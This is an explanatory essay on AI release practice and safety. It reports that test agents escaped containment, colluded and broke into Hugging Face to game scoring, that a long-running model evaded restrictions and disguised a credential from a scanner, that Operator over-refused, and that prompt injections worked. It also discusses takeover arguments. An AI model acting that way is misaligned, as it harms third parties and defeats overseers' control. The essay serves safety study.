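Releasing a chatbot and releasing an agent could also count as versions of one job or as two jobs. OpenAI had run ChatGPT for just over two years when it released an agent called Operator in January 2025. Operator uses a web browser much as a person does, by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing, so it can order groceries or book a table. If a chatbot misreads a request, the user can ignore the bad answer, but an agent that misreads one can order the wrong groceries.

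Developers do many of the same things when releasing chatbots and agents, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, giving users access gradually and watching for abuse. The table sorts thirteen parts of a release by how far developers could rely on what they had learned from chatbots. Some placements are judgement calls. For example, chatbots that search the web are also exposed to hostile instructions in web pages, but the usual result is a misleading answer.

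| Part of a release | Carried over from chatbots? | What is different with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse monitoring | Yes | Reviewers have to check actions as well as text |
| Content classifiers (programs that flag harmful text) | Yes | Harmless-looking text can lead to a harmful action |
| Staged access | Yes | Very little |
| Rollback | Yes | The old model returns, but the agent's past actions stand |
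| Incident handling | Yes | An incident can begin long before release |
| Red-teaming (attacking the system to find its weak points) | Partly | Testers must avoid doing the harm they are testing for |
| Refusal training | Partly | The model must turn down harmful actions as well as harmful questions |
| Permissions | No | Someone must decide which sites and tools the agent may use |
| Irreversible actions | No | The agent can send, buy and delete |
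| Containment | No | An agent under test can reach other people's computers |
| Hostile instructions in web pages | No | Strangers can redirect the agent without the user's knowledge |
| Long unattended runs | No | Nobody reads each step |
| Many agents together | No | Agents can share information and divide up work |

### What OpenAI learned from a bad chatbot update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

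OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The sycophancy came partly from a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

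OpenAI decided to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also added sycophancy tests to its release checks. Both practices apply just as well to agents, whose developers must also weigh testers' concerns against good test scores.

Rollback is less useful with agents than with chatbots. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return all users to the earlier version of GPT-4o. Restoring an earlier version of Operator would not recall an email that Operator had sent to the wrong person. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update did not undo the effects of any bad advice that users had already followed either, but a person has to decide to act on a chatbot's advice.

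### From ChatGPT to Operator

OpenAI reused much of its chatbot work for its Operator agent. The *Operator System Card* (2025), published with the agent, describes its tests and safeguards, including a risk assessment that drew on earlier releases. OpenAI applied its existing usage policies, planned automated and human review to catch abuse, and gave access to a limited group first. It also tested Operator on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) found in real ChatGPT conversations. Operator responded safely to 100% of them and GPT-4o to 97%. A company that had never run a chatbot would have had to invent such attacks or copy published ones.

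Red-teaming carried over less completely, because testers can delete a chatbot's worst answer, but an agent tricked into making a fraudulent payment actually makes it. OpenAI recruited outside testers in twenty countries but asked them to avoid tasks that could do real harm, so some built mock websites, databases and emails to attack. OpenAI concedes that the testers' findings may not capture the worst that could happen.

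Operator refused harmful requests in conversation at least as well as GPT-4o. Both models scored 100% on OpenAI's standard test of such requests, and on a harder one Operator scored 92% and GPT-4o 80%. OpenAI had to write new tests for harmful actions, such as buying illegal goods. Operator refused 97% of those tasks, but GPT-4o has no score on them for comparison.

Operator was also much too cautious. It scored 55% on the part of the standard test that checks for needless refusals, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI says it tuned the first release this way on purpose. A model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more harmful tasks, so the 97% does not show that Operator could tell harmful from harmless actions as well as GPT-4o could tell harmful from harmless questions.

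In May 2025, OpenAI gave Operator a newer model, o3, and reports that it kept the same layers of safeguards (OpenAI, 2025). In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and open a user's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the three on the same tests.

| Share of cases handled correctly | Operator, January | Operator with o3, May | ChatGPT agent, July |
|---|---|---|---|
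| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisting theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asking the user before an action that needs approval | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the May version of Operator on four of the five measures, and on the last it did worse than the January version too. OpenAI does not give the number of cases in these tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The tests also measure the model alone, without the monitors OpenAI added around it.

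Over the same period, OpenAI's models improved at refusing harmful requests in conversation. ChatGPT agent scored higher than o3 in all eleven categories of a hard test. The improvement did not extend to refusing bank transfers, so good behaviour in chat did not reliably predict behaviour with tools, even though this was OpenAI's third agent in seven months.

### Mistakes that users cannot undo

OpenAI ran its agent Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks users might set, such as shopping and managing email, to see how often it would make harmful mistakes. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

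OpenAI's main remedy was to train Operator to ask the user before it finished anything with lasting effects. In a test on 607 tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If five tasks in 100 go seriously wrong without confirmations, about one in 200 would still go wrong with them. With only 100 tasks, though, the starting rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The remedy also depends on users reading the question. Someone who has approved fifty correct purchases may approve the next one without looking, and the test didn't measure how often users catch mistakes.

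OpenAI also made Operator pause on sensitive sites, such as email, whenever the user stopped watching. Anthropic used similar controls when it began testing a Claude agent for the Chrome browser in August 2025. Users chose which websites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some kinds of site altogether, including financial ones.

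Anthropic relaxed the confirmations when it released the browser agent to all paying customers in 2026. It let Claude act without approval by default and added a classifier that checks each action against the user's request. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves. Those who leave the default on are spared constant questions, but they rely on the classifier to catch mistakes they would once have had a chance to see.

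### Hostile instructions in web pages

Agents read text that strangers have written. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent may carry it out as if it came from the user. Chatbot developers had practice defending against users who try to trick the model, but in prompt injection the user is the victim. Anthropic says browser agents are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or document might contain an attack, and because the agent can do many things that an attacker would want done.

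OpenAI tested Operator on 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions of the model. Operator fell for 62% of them without safeguards, 47% with only written instructions to be careful, and 23% after training. Because OpenAI already knew about these attacks, the figures are weak evidence of how Operator would handle new ones. OpenAI also added a separate monitor that watches the screen and pauses the agent. The monitor was catching 79% of attacks when testers had found new ones, and a day later, after an update, it caught 99% of a set of 77.

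Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a trial with 1,000 subscribers. Before the trial, Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 kinds of attack. In one, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. For four kinds of attack that only work in a browser, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic judged that 11.2% was too high for a general release.

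Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports the results a year later. Every attack in the older test had failed against newer models, so Anthropic switched to stronger attacks written by professional testers. These succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and the best safeguards of that time lowered the rate only to 16.7%. The rate against Opus 5 was 3.8% without extra safeguards and zero with the new ones. Among the newest models with full safeguards, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate, at 0.3%.

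Most of this improvement came from training. When an attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library and trains later models on it. OpenAI had similarly collected jailbreaks from ChatGPT, so the routine of gathering attacks and learning from them carried over from chatbots. But Anthropic had to collect the attacks from agents, and the rates fell as it collected more. Practice with agents seems to have mattered more than practice with chatbots, although the 2026 results cover only attacks that Anthropic's testers had thought of.

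### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two serious incidents in July 2026 began during testing. In the first, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. It had cut them off from the internet and from one another, and had turned off the filters that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks, to see the models' full ability. Some agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level control of some of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

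Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

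The agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that they were looking for the solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program. Hiding the answers better would deal with the problem OpenAI describes but not the one METR describes.

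Long unattended runs made the problem worse. In a chat, a person reads each answer and can give up on a hopeless question. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work.

METR also found that the agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the rest. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of its training. It had trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and some used improvised channels when the tool was missing. This resembles negative transfer in the models, since practice that helped on one kind of task led to worse behaviour on another.

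Teams of agents can also be less safe than one agent even when no agent is cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on software and consulting work. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on, which accounted for much of the difference in safety. Group discussion and criticism of one another's work did not reliably improve safety, but putting one agent in charge of safety did, as did having a coordinating agent write out safety requirements. A developer who has only released chatbots has had little reason to learn this, because each conversation normally involves one model and one person.

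### The UK government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the agents open access to the internet and turned off some safety filters, as it usually does to find out what a model could do if misused.

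Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, adds that agents invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

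As in OpenAI's test, faults in the set-up had left tasks with no apparent solution. The testers also had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary for "models with alignment training", meaning training to behave as their developers intend. The testers expected good conduct learned in training to transfer to a long hacking task, but it did not.

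In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario with Mythos 5. Telling the model that the target was a real and uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. METR found something similar at Hugging Face, where agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. The students who remembered the fortress story but did not use it on the ray puzzle also failed to act on what they knew, though in a milder way.

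These results are about a different kind of restraint from the one OpenAI tested in Operator. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The agents in the two July incidents had a permitted goal but chose a harmful way of reaching it, a problem that seldom comes up in chat. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they might behave differently when they believe the situation is real.

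OpenAI's experiments were more encouraging. One version of the test measured how often agents broke into systems outside their task. When OpenAI gave the model the instructions and software from its products, that rate fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI designed the experiments after it knew what had gone wrong. The results can still fit with AISI's finding, because a product's instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, while AISI added only the fact that the target was real.

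### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. It was also rewriting safety rules that dated mostly from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that would require such a pause.

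The first changes did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research model got limited internet access from a restricted training environment, and that the mechanism for stopping it failed. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

During this pause OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to document the safety of each advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This documentation would be modelled on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI borrowed the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and concedes that a safety case for an AI model will be hard to make as rigorous as theirs, because each new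 level of ability brings unplanned behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate rules for research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Advanced training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for holes, and staff can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

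Containment, the halt system and the attacks by OpenAI's own models are new work, since an experimental chatbot that only writes text has no means of escape. Other remedies extend existing ones. OpenAI already used programs to check the reasoning of some models for signs of trouble, mainly agents that write code for its staff. It has now extended these programs to training and testing, and expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

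### What chatbot experience could have supplied

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 26 May some got onto the internet from a training run, and at about that time an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and gaining internet access they were not meant to have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a server, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and restarted the tests two days later, but the agents broke out again the next day.

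Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

In April 2025, during the sycophancy episode, OpenAI overruled testers who felt that something was off. It learned from this to take early signs more seriously, even when nobody can measure them. The same lesson applied in June 2026, when its staff let a hacking test continue after an alarm. But OpenAI had written the lesson into its checks on product launches, and the test was not a launch, so those checks would not have prompted anyone to apply it.

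OpenAI also had safeguards that it was not using. It reports that its product filters would have flagged the hacking tasks as unsafe, but they would not have helped much, since they would have blocked the test along with the attack. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI had built that reviewer for Codex, its programming agent, so it counts as focal experience with agents. The general idea of having one model check another's output came from work on chatbots.

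Long practice at releasing chatbots might even have done harm by teaching developers to focus their precautions on release. A chatbot can hurt hardly anyone until it has users. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released, but covers models used internally only in some cases. Agents can do damage months before anyone decides to release them, so a habit of checking at launch would leave the most dangerous period poorly protected.

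But this would be negative transfer only if a comparable organisation without chatbot experience had done better. AISI is a partial comparison, because it has never released a chatbot and its job is to test models. It made much the same mistakes as OpenAI, setting impossible tasks, turning off filters and relying on the containment or the model's training for protection. Inexperience with capable agents, which both organisations shared, is therefore a simpler explanation for the failure than chatbot habits.

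### Experienced and new developers

The known incidents do not allow a direct comparison between developers with and without long chatbot experience. Most of them come from experienced companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under test reached real organisations, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. This does not show that experience makes things worse, because the same companies have the most capable models, probably run the most agents and let outsiders investigate. A new company with no recorded incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

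The catalogue entries in the AI Agent Index do not settle the question either. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists things such as the developer's safety framework, its published documents and what the agent can see and do. These facts help a buyer compare products, but a researcher would need to know how often each one goes wrong for a given amount of use. With such figures, the equation for surgeons would apply here too:

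log(odds of an incident in a run) = developer + model's ability + date + b × (earlier agent releases) + c × (earlier chatbot releases)

The value of chatbot experience would be c, which would be hard to estimate even with good records. Only a handful of companies have released many chatbots or many agents, and those with many chatbots tend to have many agents too, so it would be hard to separate b from c. Companies with no chatbot history often build their agents on a model from a company that has one. When OpenAI opened Operator's underlying model to other developers in March 2025, it also passed on some of Operator's safety checks. A new company's agent would then have a good record partly because of OpenAI's experience, and c would look smaller than it is.

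The Decoder reports that METR has called on companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases. If the logs also recorded how many runs there were, how long each lasted and whether the agent was in testing or in use, researchers could at least compare the same developer's early and late agents, as Kc and Staats did with surgeons.

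## Systems far more capable than today's

A company releasing its fifth agent can learn from the previous four, but no one has focal experience with an AI system that could defeat any human effort to control it, because no such system exists yet. The developers of the first one would have to rely on what they had learned from weaker systems. AI researchers disagree sharply about how useful that related experience would be. Much of the debate is about iterative deployment, the policy of releasing a series of increasingly capable systems so that the developer and society can learn from each before the next.

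### The case for learning by release

OpenAI is the best-known defender of the policy, although in 2019 it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement OpenAI published in early 2025, traces that decision to the company's former belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, would arrive as a sudden leap. If so, developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the one before. On this view, people learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, and a developer that holds systems back loses that practice.

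Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had in fact released GPT-2 in increasingly large versions during 2019, which looks like an early case of iterative deployment. Brundage's main complaint was that the new statement favours releasing a model unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence will usually be scarce for a system that hardly anyone has used.

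The best evidence that using a model can reveal behaviour its tests missed comes from a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave some of its staff access. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post the results of an experiment only on the company's internal message system, but the experiment's public instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on GitHub. It also disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's tests had not covered this kind of persistence. Earlier models had gone back to the user when something blocked them.

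OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews a run as a whole instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier runs, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

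OpenAI also found, though it gives no numbers, that when a model did better on tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in use. The policy depends on this kind of transfer. The company published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. One episode does not refute the other, because staff using the long-running model had safeguards that the hacking test lacked, but the lesson had not reached the people running the test.

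The policy also depends on each step being small, and until recently the evidence supported that. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that several companies had trained models at a much larger scale than before without a very large jump in ability. If a new model is only a little more capable than the last, switching to it is more like a heart surgeon going from double to triple bypasses than taking up an unfamiliar operation.

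Finally, OpenAI argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as systems improve. It describes the present as a brief period in which AI can give people who defend computer networks an advantage over attackers. Defenders can use that advantage only if they have access to the models.

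In a 2025 statement, OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and expects that some future systems may be too dangerous to release normally. It might instead test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the statement strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

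### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the best-known opposing argument in 2022. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, developed it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which turns on the difference between systems that cannot yet overpower people and systems that can. The argument has six premises:

1. AI will keep improving past the human level, and at some point a system will be able to take control from people if it tries.
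2. If a system like that has the wrong goals, it will kill everyone, so its developers will not get a second attempt.
3. Everything that developers learn beforehand will come from systems that could not have taken control.
4. Some of the most serious problems will not appear in those weaker systems, or will come back after developers have fixed them once.
5. Developers will therefore have to get a hard problem right on the first critical try, and people usually solve hard problems only after many failures.
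6. Developers cannot simply wait until they are sure, because within a few years several others will be able to build the same kind of system.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a MIRI introduction to the subject, conclude that if researchers build a system far more capable than today's with anything like today's understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, calls the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book hyperbolic. But the argument would still matter if its conclusion were much less certain, since few people would accept even a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Even Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful system with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people.

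A weak system has no realistic chance of taking control, so its good behaviour shows little about what it would do if it had one. Yudkowsky's main example of a problem that might appear late is a system that behaves well to deceive its developers. He imagines deception appearing about halfway through the list of problems that a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people at almost everything) would have. About half of the problems would then appear only after developers could no longer trust what they saw.

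New York's rules for keyhole gallbladder surgery dealt with the danger of first cases by requiring an experienced supervisor. Nobody could play that part for a superintelligence. The learning curve for surgeons also assumes that there will be a next patient. For the first dangerous release, the equation has no term for focal experience:

log(odds of disaster) = a + c × (earlier releases of weaker systems)

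The result depends on c, the value of a related case. If the odds of disaster start out even and a developer has released 20 weaker systems, a c of −0.2, an invented figure, lowers the chance of disaster to about 2%, while a c of −0.02 lowers it only to about 40%. Kc and Staats could estimate the value of a related heart operation because their records included both patients who lived and patients who died. Nobody has a record of dangerous releases from which to estimate c, and if Yudkowsky's argument is right, nobody could compile one after the first failure.

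### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks Yudkowsky treats two claims as one. The first is that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and the second is that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano agrees with the first but disagrees with the second, and he expects people to learn a lot from the failures of weaker systems.

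The 2026 incidents partly support Christiano's view. The agents cheated, colluded and escaped, which are the kinds of behaviour that worry Yudkowsky, but they did so early, when people could still stop them and study what they had done.

Yudkowsky had already accepted in 2022 that developers could learn a great deal from weaker systems, so the two are closer than their exchange suggests. He doubts this will be enough. Researchers can try to produce a dangerous behaviour deliberately in a weak model and practise fixing it. He argues that this would protect people only if the researchers foresaw all of the dangerous problems, reproduced each in a realistic form, and found fixes that also worked on a much stronger system, which he thinks is unlikely. The two therefore disagree mainly about the fourth premise, that some serious problems will not appear in time.

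The long-running model offers evidence for both sides. It forgot instructions more as runs grew longer, so a developer could have predicted the problem in long runs by measuring it in short ones. But earlier models had stopped when they were blocked, and nothing in OpenAI's tests predicted that this one would try to get round restrictions. A developer can plan for a weakness that grows steadily, but it usually discovers a new kind of behaviour when the behaviour happens. OpenAI found the attempts to get round restrictions during limited use and could respond, whereas the fourth premise concerns behaviour that first appears when a response is no longer possible.

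Even if progress is steady, the danger in the argument remains, because a quantity that grows smoothly can still pass a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for hacking ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's models had been improving at hacking for years, but the company had never had to protect the public from one that could do this.

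Bensinger and colleagues also doubt that progress will stay gradual. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If general ability rose that fast, developers would have little time with systems at roughly the human level. But Go is a single game in which a computer can practise against itself millions of times, and general ability has so far risen less abruptly.

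The gradualists have never ruled out a fast rise. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls Christiano their leading representative and notes that even he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. By November 2026 he was more worried. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of a superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of AI taking control from people in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went at full speed without precautions. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

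According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects that correcting models that cheat, and building better systems to grade their work, will help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will work out the solution themselves as they improve. Christiano thinks people can learn from weaker systems, but he expects at least some of the lessons to stop applying within a few generations.

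### Which failures people can take back

Iterative deployment works only while people can recover from the failures they learn from. So far they have, though not always completely. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on GitHub, nobody was hurt and the company quickly withdrew the post. But other people had already seen the method, a faster way to train a small language model, and they used it in their own entries to a public contest. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

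The same problem could be far more serious if a dangerous model escaped. Christiano worries that leading companies' security is too weak for them to delay releasing a very powerful system, because someone might steal it or the methods for building it. A company could then see the warning signs and decide to stop, but others could still release it. He therefore wants companies to pause further progress in their training methods until they can protect their models and research secrets.

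OpenAI's 2025 statement lists harms ranging from ones that affect a single person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It also predicts that the world after AGI may differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. Experience with the present world would be a weak guide to one that had changed so much, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the next system will closely resemble the last.

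To reduce the danger of permanent failures, OpenAI proposes testing the riskiest systems in secure, restricted settings. People could then make mistakes without permanent harm, provided the systems cannot get out. The agents of 2026 escaped their restricted settings while still far short of superintelligence. Models that notice they are being tested, as some did in AISI's replays, may also behave differently outside the tests.

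### How long developers have to learn

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In March 2025, METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the best models' horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

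The last column below shows how much the length of tasks within reach grows in six months at each rate. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Greenblatt.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Average from 2019 to early 2025 | 210 days | 1.8 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 2.6 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | 110 days | 3.2 times |

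If a developer took six months to understand a failure and correct its methods, it would apply the lesson to models that could handle longer tasks than before, nearly twice as long under the old average and more than three times as long now. At METR's latest rate, the horizon would have grown by about 70% in the 84 days between the first escape of OpenAI's agents onto the internet and the company's first pause in training.

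Faster growth also means fewer releases before systems reach a given level of ability. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, requires a little over six doublings. That would take 22 months at the current rate and about three and a half years at the old one. If a company released a model every two and a half months, it could learn from about nine releases at the current rate instead of 17, and each would be a bigger step from the one before. These figures show only how the time for learning shrinks, because a system that can do a year of software work in one go may not be able to overpower anyone.

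Even people whose job is to measure AI progress have misjudged it. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, a model released two and a half months after that one had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the prediction was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A developer that plans safeguards for next year's models has to make the same kind of prediction.

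The horizon is also getting harder to measure. The 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do almost everything in the test and few of the tasks were long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR had more skilled people do the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

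A doubling of the time horizon does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the early part of the trend, but all the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, where longer tasks get steadily harder for AI.

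Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's trend greatly overstates what models can do in real work. Naam compared horizons at an 80% success rate, projected from METR's measure, with figures OpenAI and Google have published from inside their own companies. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If Naam is right, developers have more time than the METR figures imply. Naam acknowledges some objections, including that Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, may be well ahead. Unreliable systems can also do damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so danger could rise quickly even if reliability at ordinary work rises slowly.

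Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its account of Anthropic, estimated in early November that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with AI research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds a strong case that AI research will be automated early, but is less sure that progress would then keep speeding up by itself, since companies might run short of computing power for experiments.

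Models do worse on those of METR's tests that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. Models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can most easily train models on work that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics, and it is unclear how far this practice carries over to work that is hard to mark.

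Christiano's hope depends on how well the models' own skills transfer from one task to another. Working out how to control a superintelligence partly involves designing good tests and judging arguments that cannot be marked automatically. If AI systems improve at this work much more slowly than at writing code, they will make the next system more capable before they help anyone make it safe.

### Lessons about running a release and lessons about models

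A developer learns both how to run a release and how its models tend to behave. The long-running model made some of OpenAI's knowledge about models obsolete within one generation, but OpenAI could notice this because it had practice in running a limited release. The table sorts some conclusions developers could have drawn from earlier releases, including those of OpenAI's first agents.

| What earlier releases taught | Kind of lesson | How it has fared |
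|---|---|---|
| Start with a few users, watch them and be ready to pause | Running a release | Worked for the long-running model |
| Turn each real failure into a test for later models | Running a release | Later models behaved more safely in use |
| A model that meets a restriction will stop and ask the user | Model behaviour | Failed with the long-running model |
| A run is safe if each action in it looks acceptable | Model behaviour | Failed with the long-running model |
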